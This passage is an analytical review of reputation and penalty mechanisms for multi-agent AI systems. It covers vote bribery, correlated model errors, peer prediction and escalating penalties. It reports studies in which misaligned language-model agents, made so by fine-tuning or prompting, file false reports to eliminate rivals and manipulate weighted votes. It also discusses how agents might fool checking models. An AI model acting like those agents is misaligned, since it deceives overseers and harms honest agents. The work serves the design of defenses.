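Blockchain developers faced this problem earlier, with money rather than reputation at stake. In SchellingCoin, a proposed scheme, people vote on a fact and everyone who sides with the majority receives a reward. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, applies a similar principle to legal-style disputes. Jurors deposit tokens, and those who vote against the ruling lose some of them to those who voted for it.

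Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a way to corrupt such a vote for free, which he credited to Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is 0. An attacker promises to pay slightly more than the normal reward, P + ε, to anyone who votes 1, but only if 0 wins. A voter then faces these payoffs:

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority votes 0 | P | P + ε |
| The majority votes 1 | 0 | P |

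A voter earns more by voting 1, whatever the others do. If everyone votes 1 for that reason, 1 wins and the attacker owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the bribe compensates them if it fails.

Buterin considered several fixes. Each round of voting could decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, but an attacker who bribed voters in one later round would also give voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate with the attack. Voters could split their votes to collect both the reward and the bribe, but each voter would then gain by switching to 1, the bribed answer. A third idea, from Paul Sztorc, is to take large deposits from the minority when a vote is close. This raises the necessary bribe from one reward to a whole deposit, but honest voters who end up in the minority also lose much more. Buterin allowed that such schemes might still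 work in practice if enough voters are altruistic.

The same bribe could work in a reputation system, though the attacker would have to offer something the operator values more than the points at risk.

UMA, for example, is a service whose token holders vote to settle disputed facts for other blockchain applications, and a vote counts as correct if it is on the winning side. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0* documentation, a voter loses 0.1 percent of their staked tokens for each incorrect or missed vote, and the voters who were correct share the proceeds. OpenZeppelin (2022), which audited the code, describes the mechanism as moving stake from minority voters and absentees to majority voters.

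In March 2025 UMA's voters settled a bet on Polymarket, a prediction market, about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. The market resolved to "yes" after more than $7 million in trading, although nobody had signed a deal. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* described an attack by one of the five largest stakers, who voted "yes" with about 1.3 million tokens. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quoted a pseudonymous user with another explanation, that the large holders who vote in every dispute had ignored a clarification of the rules to collect their rewards and avoid slashing. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* recorded that Polymarket admitted the result was unexpected but refused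 refunds.

The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. CoinDesk found no large profit for any of the participants, which fits careless conformity somewhat better than a planned attack. On the other hand, the penalty would have taken only 1,300 of 1.3 million staked tokens. UMA keeps votes secret until voting closes, but this didn't prevent the result. Large holders who vote in every dispute may be able to guess how the others will vote.

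UMA has changed the rules around its vote more than the penalty. Settling a dispute now takes 65 percent agreement rather than a simple majority, and a vote that falls short goes to another round. In September 2025, UMA also began to restrict who may propose the outcome of a Polymarket bet. UMA's *Default proposer whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months with an accuracy above 95 percent, which amounts to a reputation threshold. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which proposed the new contract, still sends disputes to UMA's stakers.

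### When most agents share one mistake

Judging agents by agreement can also punish correct agents when nobody is voting strategically. Suppose eleven agents each have a score of 0.8, and eight of them run on the same base model. A misconception in that model leads all eight to choose B on one question, while the other three correctly choose A. B wins the score-weighted vote by 6.4 to 2.4. The moving average then lowers the scores of the three correct agents to 0.72 and raises those of the other eight to 0.82.

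After five such questions in a row, the three correct agents each have a score of 0.47. If the slashing threshold is 0.5 and the system resets any score below it to zero, as Larin and colleagues' does, all three lose their scores. This silences the only agents that answered correctly, so the group's later votes will look unanimous.

Even without a run of bad luck, an agent scored on how often it agrees with the majority can end up with a lower score than equally accurate agents. Suppose eleven agents are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Eight of them always vote alike, while the other three judge independently. The eight win every vote, so their scores approach 1. Each independent agent agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of votes, so its score settles around 0.68.

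Half of the votes for which an independent agent loses reputation are correct. The agent is right and the eight copies are wrong in 16 percent of votes, and the reverse happens in another 16 percent. If all eleven agents judged independently, only about one penalised vote in 40 would be correct. Agreement with the majority is therefore a good test of accuracy only when the voters are independent.

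Johnson acknowledges that agents running on the same model aren't independent, but relies on open participation to bring in different reviewers rather than requiring diversity. Larin and colleagues tested a network of about 35 agents built on only three base models, with 17 agents on one model.

### How similar the errors of different models are

Using different base models helps less than expected because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when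 they shared neither.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found even closer agreement among 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so a system that used the majority as its verdict would have penalised every model that was right on about 14 percent of the questions.

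Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). Even with access to the correct answers, weighting the judges by accuracy and other established methods of combining votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to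 correlation, and weighting them by reputation would face the same limit.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable interpretations, because Kohli defined the correct label as the one most of 100 human annotators chose and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But a separate task, in which models chose the better of two responses, gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes.

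How much damage shared errors do also depends on how many errors there are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2 percent do. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3 percent, whereas halving each checker's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0 percent.

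Gorbett and colleagues measured both correlations in 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Better models may therefore produce fewer wrong verdicts even if their remaining mistakes are more alike, and agents from different companies still need to be accurate.

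### Hidden votes, late rewards and audits

**Concealed voting** stops agents from copying each other. In a commit-reveal scheme, each agent first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its vote. Once all the fingerprints are in, the agents reveal their votes and the system checks them against the fingerprints, so no agent can change its vote after seeing the others. *TRUST* uses this method, while Larin and colleagues list it as future work. It worked well in Johnson's simulation, where some agents copied visible votes. But it can't stop an agent from predicting the majority, and an agent that shares a base model with most of the others can do that by answering the question itself.

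**Rewards for dissenters who turn out to be right** give agents a reason to oppose a majority they think is mistaken. But a dissenter is certain to be penalized and may never be rewarded. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.8 knows that B will win but is 90 percent sure that A is correct. Voting for B would raise its score to 0.82, and voting for A would lower it to 0.72. Even if the system restores a vindicated dissenter to a perfect score of 1, dissent is the better choice only if the truth comes out in at least 40 percent of cases. If the truth always comes out, the same reward is too large, because an agent gains by dissenting whenever it thinks the majority has more than a 36 percent chance of being wrong.

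**Random audits** mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. If only audited votes affect an agent's score, guessing the majority no longer helps, but evidence accumulates slowly. With audits on 5 percent of votes, an agent must cast about 2,000 votes before 100 have been audited. If agreement with the majority on the other votes still counts, audited votes need much more weight. For the agent that is 90 percent sure the majority is wrong, an audited vote would have to count about 24 times as much as an ordinary one before honest voting gave it a higher expected score. Agents must also be unable to recognise the audits, since otherwise they could answer those honestly and vote dishonestly on the rest.

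Another check takes less work because it needs no known answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check caught between 30 and 78 percent of false agreements in the models' written answers, after correction for a general tendency to answer yes. It can't catch a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a competent manipulator would.

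A system can also weight agents by their confidence instead of their agreement with others. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, tested networks of seven agents, six of them faulty. The networks reached the right decision in every round when the researchers estimated confidence from each model's internal activity, but in only 20 to 40 percent of rounds on a safety task when the agents stated their own confidence. The tests used ten selected questions per task. Reading internal activity requires access that many operators won't give, and a malicious agent asked to state its confidence can claim to be certain.

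### Peer prediction

Peer prediction still compares agents with one another, but it doesn't reward plain agreement. The original method, from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), treats each agent's report as a forecast of another agent's report and scores that forecast.

Suppose 90 percent of the contributions to a knowledge base are good, and each reviewer judges a contribution correctly 80 percent of the time. When a reviewer thinks a contribution is bad, there is still a 69 percent chance that it is good, because most contributions are, and a 62 percent chance that the next reviewer will approve it. A system that rewards reviewers for agreeing would therefore lead the first reviewer to approve it too.

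Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast of the next reviewer's report. A report of "bad" counts as a forecast that the next reviewer has a 62 percent chance of approving, and a report of "good" counts as a forecast of 78 percent. The system then applies a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true beliefs. One such rule sets the penalty to the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.237 after an honest "bad" and 0.265 after a false "good", so the reviewer does better by reporting honestly, even though they expect to be in the minority.

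This holds if the other reviewers are honest. If they instead approve everything without reading it, a reviewer who does the same loses 0.047 per contribution, while one who reports "bad" loses 0.148. Approving everything is therefore also an equilibrium, but an uninformative one, because the reports no longer depend on the contributions. In this example, all reviewers score better this way than by reviewing honestly, which loses them 0.187 on average.

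Later methods remove the reward for empty agreement. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that gives high scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. If everyone approves everything and everyone expects this, approval is no more common than predicted, so it earns nothing.

Qiu and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer, first without seeing another agent's answer and then after seeing it. The second agent's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An empty answer that everyone gives scores zero, because the expert could already predict it. The researchers proved that, if all the models start from the same beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected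 score. If beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the pool of agents and experts is large and varied enough. Other equilibria can exist, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will settle on the honest one.

The expert could be much smaller than the agents it scored. In one experiment, malicious training had made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful. Retraining it with scores from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the lost truthfulness. The method also worked when the agents were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

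Peer prediction can still reward shared mistakes, because it rewards an agent for information that helps predict other agents' answers, and a common misconception does that. In the example of eleven agents, a vote for B by one of the eight copies strongly predicts the votes of the other seven. Johnson chose not to use peer prediction partly because its assumptions may fail for models with similar training. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can help predict even a wrong one, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. This is plausible when agents write out their reasoning, but a bare vote for A reveals little about why others would choose B.

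### Experts who protect their weight

Even if the system always learns the truth, its scoring rule can give agents a reason to misreport. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) studied experts who care about their own credibility rather than the quality of the group's prediction. The incentive to misreport arises when experts report probabilities instead of casting simple votes.

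Suppose an agent believes an answer has a 70 percent chance of being correct. If the system cuts the agent's weight in proportion to the absolute difference between the agent's report and the truth (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), an honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.3. The agent can therefore expect to keep more weight by claiming a certainty it doesn't have. If the system uses the squared difference instead, the expected loss is 0.21 for the honest report and 0.3 for the exaggerated one, so the agent does best by reporting what it believes.

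Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that the choice of loss function limits what any system can achieve. When experts are honest, a system can learn to weight them so that, given enough predictions, its average loss per prediction is almost as low as the best expert's. No algorithm can guarantee this for selfish experts under absolute loss, even if it uses randomness and whether or not it makes honesty the best strategy. For squared loss, an algorithm that rewards honesty is easy to design. A system that asks agents how confident they are should therefore avoid penalties proportional to the absolute error. A system that takes only yes-or-no votes doesn't have this problem, because an agent minimises its expected loss by voting for the answer it thinks more likely.

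## How large the penalty is and how it grows with repetition

Once a system rules against an agent, a formula sets how much reputation the agent loses. A small penalty barely affects an agent that manipulates votes on purpose, but a large one can remove an honest agent's influence after a single false positive. Most designs therefore vary the penalty with the severity of the misconduct or the agent's record.

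| Rule | Loss after an adverse verdict |
|---|---|
| Fixed deduction | The same number of points for every agent |
| Proportional to the shortfall | More points the further the work falls below a required standard |
| Asymmetric | Several times what a good outcome earns |
| Escalating | More for each further offence |
| Random | A set loss, with a probability that depends on reputation |

### Fixed deductions and shortfalls

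If each adverse verdict deducts 0.2 points from an agent's reputation score, an agent at 0.9 drops to 0.7 and keeps 78 percent of its voting weight, while an agent at 0.3 drops to 0.1 and keeps only a third. A fixed deduction therefore takes the largest share of influence from the agents with the lowest scores. Multiplying the penalized agent's score by 0.8 instead takes the same share from any agent, but it never reduces a score to zero.

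Both rules penalize a near miss as much as worthless work. In *DRF*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in a system that picks language-model agents for tasks. The agents rate one another's solutions, and the system combines the ratings of each solution into a task score w, giving more weight to raters with higher reputations. If w reaches a required standard, the reputation r of the agent that produced the solution rises by 0.1 × w × (1 − r). If w falls short, that agent loses reputation, and according to the paper, lower scores should lead to larger losses.

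The printed formula does the reverse. It subtracts 0.1 × w × r, so the loss grows with the task score. Take two agents with a reputation of 0.5 and a standard of 0.6. An agent that narrowly fails with a task score of 0.5 loses 0.025, while one that submits nearly worthless work and scores 0.1 loses only 0.005. A formula that fits the description would use the shortfall as a fraction of the standard:

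loss = 0.1 × r × (0.6 − w) / 0.6.

An agent would then lose 0.008 of reputation for the near miss and 0.042 for the worthless work. Even the larger loss is slightly less than the 0.045 that an agent with the same reputation gains from a solution scoring 0.9.

In tests on 30 coding problems, the reputations of capable agents rose and those of weak agents fell. The system also solved more coding problems than the three alternatives. When it chose from 18 agents, it solved 92.9 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for the best alternative. But the researchers used the same prompt for malicious and incompetent agents, so the test shows that the system can find consistently bad agents, but not whether it can find agents that choose when to cheat. They also didn't test the penalty separately from the method of selecting agents.

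Two other features of the design weaken its penalties. An agent whose reputation exceeds 0.9 is exempt from further checks, and an agent that starts at 0.5 and always scores 0.9 reaches that level in 18 rounds. A rater with a reputation of zero also still has 37 percent as much influence as a rater with a perfect reputation.

### Penalties larger than rewards

Under an asymmetric rule that adds one point for each good vote and subtracts k points for each bad one, an agent's score falls over time only if more than 1/(1 + k) of its votes are bad. With k = 3, the threshold is 25 percent, so an honest agent's score still rises if it errs in 20 percent of its votes but falls if it errs in 30 percent.

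An otherwise accurate agent that manipulates one vote in ten also keeps gaining reputation. Setting k to 12 would lower the threshold to about 8 percent and catch this agent, but it would also lower the reputation of every honest agent with an error rate of 20 percent. Asymmetric penalties can make frequent misconduct more costly to an agent's reputation, but they can't be used to distinguish rare manipulation from ordinary error.

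A system can also tolerate a certain amount of error and penalise only the excess. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed such a penalty for online markets in which language models write product listings and sometimes invent features. The market operator can't check the features and sees only customer complaints, some of which come from buyers who weren't misled.

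A penalty in simple proportion to complaints hurts honest sellers. Each round a seller's reputation recovers by ρ × (1 − r), where ρ is the recovery rate, and falls by c times the complaint rate. If 5 percent of an honest seller's buyers complain by mistake, its reputation settles where the two effects balance, at 1 − 0.05c/ρ. A larger c deters liars more but also pushes this level down. Yang and colleagues instead use

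penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate and τ is a tolerance slightly above the normal rate of mistaken complaints. With τ at 0.075, an honest seller with a complaint rate of 5 percent loses nothing.

In simulated markets of 30 sellers, honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, 96 percent under a Beta score and 91 percent under a strong constant penalty. Without the tolerance, they kept 89 percent, the lowest share, because the rest of the formula makes penalties harsher. To set the tolerance, the operator must know how many complaints honest sellers receive. The operator can estimate this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, but only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

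### Whether a good reputation should soften the penalty

The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty grow with reputation. Yang and colleagues set λ to about 3.6, so for the same excess of complaints, the penalty is about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with none. They argue that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie produces fewer complaints, and a constant penalty would punish the most trusted liars less for each lie.

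*TRUST* does the opposite for its human auditors: the higher their reputation, the less likely they are to lose money for a vote against the consensus. The probability is

p(r) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) × (1 − r).

The framework's example sets the reward for a correct vote at 6, the penalty at 8 and p_max at 0.5. It first sets p_min to 0.2, as did the 2025 version of *TRUST*. But the framework guarantees that malicious auditors lose money only if p_min is at least 0.33, so the newer version raises it to 0.35. A wrong vote then costs an average of 2.8 for an auditor with a perfect reputation and 4 for one with a reputation of zero.

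The random draw spares many honest mistakes, but these settings are generous to bad auditors as well. The guarantee covers only auditors who vote wrongly every time. An auditor who votes against the consensus half the time has an average reputation of 0.5, and a wrong vote costs that auditor money with a probability of 0.425. The average payoff per vote is

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 × 0.425 = 1.3,

so tossing a coin is profitable. An auditor can oppose the consensus in up to about 63 percent of votes before losing money on average.

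A good record means different things in the two designs. In *TRUST*, it makes an honest mistake the more likely explanation for a wrong vote. In Yang and colleagues' market, it means that misconduct is harder to detect and reaches more buyers. Psychological evidence on how people judge each other also seems mixed. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), which models how cooperation develops, cites findings that people hold those with high reputations to stricter standards, but also findings that a good record protects them. Its model therefore includes a setting that can represent either effect.

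In weighted voting, the case for penalising reputable agents more harshly is fairly strong if the result of the vote also decides which agents were wrong. An agent with a weight of 0.9 that votes for the wrong answer outweighs two correct agents with weights of 0.4 each, so the system penalises the two correct agents instead. Influence therefore makes an agent less likely to be judged wrong, just as trust reduces complaints in the market. If the system judges votes by later outcomes or test questions, influence gives no such protection, although a reputable agent's wrong vote still does more damage.

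Yang and colleagues' experiments can't establish how steeply the penalty should increase with repetition. The operator never learns which buyers a listing misled, so the researchers had to assume how quickly complaints decline as reputation rises. They derived λ from this assumption, then tested λ in a simulation built on the same assumption.

### Penalties that depend on the record

Escalating penalties depend on the agent's history of offences rather than its overall reputation. Honest agents make occasional mistakes, but a manipulator has to offend repeatedly to gain much, so increasing the penalty for each further offence should mainly affect manipulators.

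Johnson proposes penalties that escalate from warnings to limits on activity, loss of privileges and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system lead to faster escalation than bad content does. The protocol counts violations within a time window long enough that sporadic errors should rarely lead to escalation, but it doesn't specify the length of the window or how heavily each violation counts.

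Kumal and colleagues build the record into the score. After each task, their system updates a moving average with

task performance − κ × lifetime failure rate − μ × recent anomaly rate,

where the anomaly rate averages signs of trouble, such as low quality and missed deadlines, over the latest tasks. One failure therefore counts three times: it lowers the performance figure and raises both rates. The recent rate clears once the failure drops out of the window, but the lifetime rate fades slowly. An agent that fails 20 of its first 40 tasks and never fails again still has a failure rate of 10 percent after 200 tasks.

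Switching off anomaly detection lowered task success from 93.3 to 91.6 percent. The standard deviation across the five runs was more than 2 points, so this is weak evidence that the extra penalties help.

A penalty can also vary in length. Zhang and colleagues restrict an agent for three tasks after suspicious behaviour and let its influence recover once their detector has left enough of its proposals unflagged. An answer the system can't read doesn't count as malicious but does count towards the three tasks, so a restricted agent could get through part of the restriction by submitting gibberish. It would still need acceptable proposals to clear its record.

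### False reports as a weapon

The most detailed experimental evidence on escalating penalties comes from Ye and Steinhardt's simulations of competing agents that report one another. The sanction for breaking a rule is removal from the simulation, which ends the agent's earnings. Reputation only determines how much an agent's reports count in what amounts to a weighted vote on whether to investigate another agent, so an agent that breaks rules but files no false reports keeps its score until the system removes it. The experiments test penalties for agents that abuse this vote.

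The researchers built three environments. In a social media market, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In a chatbot contest of the same size, pairs of agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the winner. In a fishery, 4 to 20 agents take fish from a lake that starts with 3,000, and the stock collapses if they leave fewer than 100. The rules for these environments are adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries, respectively. Every simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds.

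Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers created bad agents in two ways:

- They fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further, on bad advice and insecure computer code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The good agents received equivalent training on good advice and secure code.
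- They prompted a model to misbehave. The mildest of three prompts told it to win at all costs, a second hinted that it could use the rules to eliminate competitors, and the third told it to do so with false reports.

In the first tests, the system removed every reported agent immediately. The fine-tuned bad agents broke more rules than the good ones. In the social media market and the chatbot contest, most of the bad agents' reports were also false, although their training had not involved reporting. One bad agent reasoned that a rival sold a similar product and "it's always good to eliminate competition". In these two environments, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

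In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt interpret this as strategic, because overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. The prompted agents were less selective. Told only to win at all costs, they filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

The chatbot result needs some caution because the prompt may have suggested using reports to get ahead. The agents rarely thought about reporting at first, so the researchers asked them all to consider both how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. However, the social media agents received no such prompt and behaved similarly, and so did agents built on a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. More fine-tuning on bad examples led to more false reports, whereas the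 number of competitors made no clear difference.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this first mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others.

| Mechanism | Effect of a report | Cost of a false report to its author |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target at once | None |
| Checked | A small model checks the target and removes it if the violation is clear | None |
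| Backfire | As in Checked | Removal |
| RepVote | Adds the author's reputation to the target's suspicion total, which triggers a check at 2/3 | Reputation falls |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | Reputation falls further with each false report |

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. Once an agent's reputation falls below 2/3, its report alone can no longer trigger one. After a check, the system updates the reputations of all the agents that contributed and resets the target's total.

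To compare the mechanisms, the researchers tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents that each one had removed by the end of each round. Normalised AUC is the area under the curve of the first share plotted against the second, divided by the area that random removal would give over the same range. A value of 1 means the mechanism does no better than chance. If a mechanism removes rule-breakers three times as fast as compliant agents throughout, the value is 3.

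The table shows the results for fine-tuned agents and for agents with explicit instructions to abuse reports.

| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
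| Social media, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Its lowest value was 1.77. Backfire was the best mechanism in five of the six combinations where prompts hinted at or demanded abuse, but it scored 0.72 against fine-tuned chatbots, the worst result in the study.

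Backfire works well against agents that constantly file false reports, because each rejected report removes a bad agent. But it also removes good agents whenever they make a mistake or the checking model rejects one of their accurate reports. In the social media market with agents told only to win, Backfire had removed about as many rule-breakers as EscRepVote by the end, but about twice as many compliant agents. Under EscRepVote, bad agents lose influence but stay until others report them for breaking a rule, so removal is slower in some settings.

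The case for EscRepVote therefore depends on not knowing what kind of misconduct to expect. Backfire averages 3.0 across all 12 combinations, and EscRepVote averages 2.8. Removal would work better for a designer who expects blatant abuse, but a designer who wants to avoid disasters has reason to prefer the reputation penalty.

Cautious mechanisms also tend to score higher on this measure, so a high score doesn't mean that a mechanism has removed most of the rule-breakers. If the ratio stays steady, a mechanism that removes 10 percent of rule-breakers and 1 percent of compliant agents scores 10. One that removes 80 percent of rule-breakers and 20 percent of compliant agents scores only 4, even though it catches eight times as many rule-breakers.

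EscRepVote also used fewer of the checking model's tokens than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, because reports from discredited agents triggered fewer checks. Across all 12, its token use ranged from 37 percent less than Checked's to 71 percent more.

### Three formulas for the same offences

RepVote and EscRepVote calculate reputation from an agent's valid reports v and false reports f. Both use a form of the Beta score with a more optimistic starting point:

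reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty).

The symmetric rule in RepVote sets the penalty for f false reports to f. An asymmetric rule sets it to k × f, with k = 3. Under the escalating rule in EscRepVote, the penalty is k for the first false report, 2k for the second and so on, for a total of k × f(f + 1)/2.

For an agent with ten valid and ten false reports, the numerator is 12 under every rule. The symmetric penalty is 10, which gives 12/23 = 0.52. The asymmetric penalty is 30, which gives 12/43 = 0.28. The escalating penalty is 3 + 6 + 9 + … + 30 = 165, which gives 12/178 = 0.07.

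| | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation after one false report | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reputation after ten valid and ten false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Valid reports needed to offset one false report | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Valid reports needed to offset two | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Valid reports needed to offset ten | 20 | 60 | 330 |
| Most false reports among 300 without ending below 2/3 | 100 | 42 | 9 |

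If an agent keeps filing equal numbers of valid and false reports, its reputation settles at 0.5 under the symmetric rule and 0.25 under the asymmetric one. Under the escalating rule, its reputation keeps falling towards zero, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit for valid reports grows only in proportion to their number. An agent can stay above its starting reputation indefinitely with up to a third of its reports false under the symmetric rule and up to a seventh under the asymmetric one, but not with any fixed share of false reports under the escalating rule.

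### What escalation costs honest agents

The same formulas apply to honest agents that make mistakes. Suppose the checking model rejects 5 percent of an honest agent's reports. The agent's reputation approaches 0.95 under the symmetric rule and 0.86 under the asymmetric rule. Under the escalating rule, it drops below the starting value of 2/3 after about 107 reports and reaches 0.20 after 1,000. If the model rejects 10 percent, the agent's reputation under the escalating rule is back at its starting value after 20 reports and keeps falling.

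Escalating the penalty with the number of offences therefore penalises agents for filing more reports. At the same 5 percent error rate, an agent that has filed 100 reports ends up with a reputation of 0.68, while one that has filed 1,000 ends up with 0.20. The experiments lasted at most 15 rounds, too short to reveal much of this effect. Counting only the offences in an agent's latest 100 reports would largely prevent it, keeping the busier agent near 0.68 as well.

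Recovery from one or two mistakes can be difficult even in a short simulation. An agent that begins with a false report needs six valid ones to return to 2/3, and after a second false report it needs 18. But each report that the checking model confirms also removes its target, leaving fewer rule-breakers to report. In a group of 16 with eight bad agents, an agent with two early mistakes couldn't return to 2/3 even if it earned one valid report for each of the eight.

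An agent also earns credit only when the system checks its reports. After one false report, an agent's reputation is 1/3, so a check takes place only if another agent reports the same target or the agent reports it again in a later round. At a reputation of 0.07, the agent would have to report one target ten times to trigger a check on its own. Recovery is therefore possible but depends largely on other agents making the same accusation, so an agent that is the only one to notice a violation is the least likely to regain its influence.

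The system could instead check a random sample of reports from agents with low reputations. This would require more checks and give bad agents a few more chances to have a false report accepted, but an honest agent's recovery would no longer depend on its peers. Ye and Steinhardt did not test this.

The agents in these experiments also didn't learn that their reputation had fallen. They saw who had been removed but not whose reports the system had checked or rejected, so honest agents had no signal to be more careful and dishonest ones couldn't learn from the penalty. The gains over Checked therefore come from containment, since the system gave less weight to unreliable accusers.

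### How much of the gain comes from escalation

EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the two differ in both asymmetry and escalation. Ye and Steinhardt analysed the asymmetric rule without escalation mathematically but didn't simulate it, so the main comparison can't separate the effects of the two features.

A smaller experiment varied k in EscRepVote from 1 to 7 in nine of the combinations. With k = 1, the first false report counts no more than a valid one, but the penalty still escalates. This version beat RepVote in six of the nine combinations, which suggests that escalation is useful by itself. The standard value of k = 3 was best in six of the nine, and k = 1 was never best.

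These differences are uncertain because the smaller experiment used only four random seeds per setting. In the chatbot contest with agents told only to win, k = 3 scored 3.13 in this experiment but 3.93 in the main one, which used eight seeds. That gap is larger than many of the differences between values of k. For example, in the social media market with prompts that hinted at abuse, k = 3 beat k = 1 by only 0.06 (2.56 to 2.50). The results are therefore stronger evidence for some escalation than for any particular rate.

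Ye and Steinhardt name other limits. Their agents are either good or bad from the start, whereas a real agent might behave well for a long time before turning malicious. The populations are fixed, so no agent can arrive later or return under a new identity. The mathematical results assume that an agent files false reports at a steady rate and doesn't adapt to its current reputation. The simulations also didn't include attacks on the checking model. An agent that could fool that model would have its false reports confirmed and gain reputation from them.

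## Where to set the thresholds

An agent loses nothing until it crosses the threshold that triggers the penalty, however large the penalty is. The system slashes honest agents for bad luck if the designer sets the threshold too low, and lets manipulators keep their votes if it is too high. Most systems have several thresholds, and they need different settings.

### Four thresholds and an observation window

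One threshold sets how much evidence is needed to start a check. Ye and Steinhardt add up the reputations of the agents that report a target and check the target once the total reaches 2/3. This threshold can be fairly low, since a check uses some computing time but takes nothing from an innocent agent.

The threshold for conduct that leads to a penalty needs to be stricter. To measure rule-breaking in their simulations, Ye and Steinhardt had a judge model rate each agent's conduct as 0, 0.5 or 1, and counted only a 1, meaning a clear violation. A more expensive judge model agreed with the first on 81 to 89 percent of the agents. Compared with the more expensive judge, the cheaper one missed violations more often than it flagged violations that weren't there, as expected with a strict standard.

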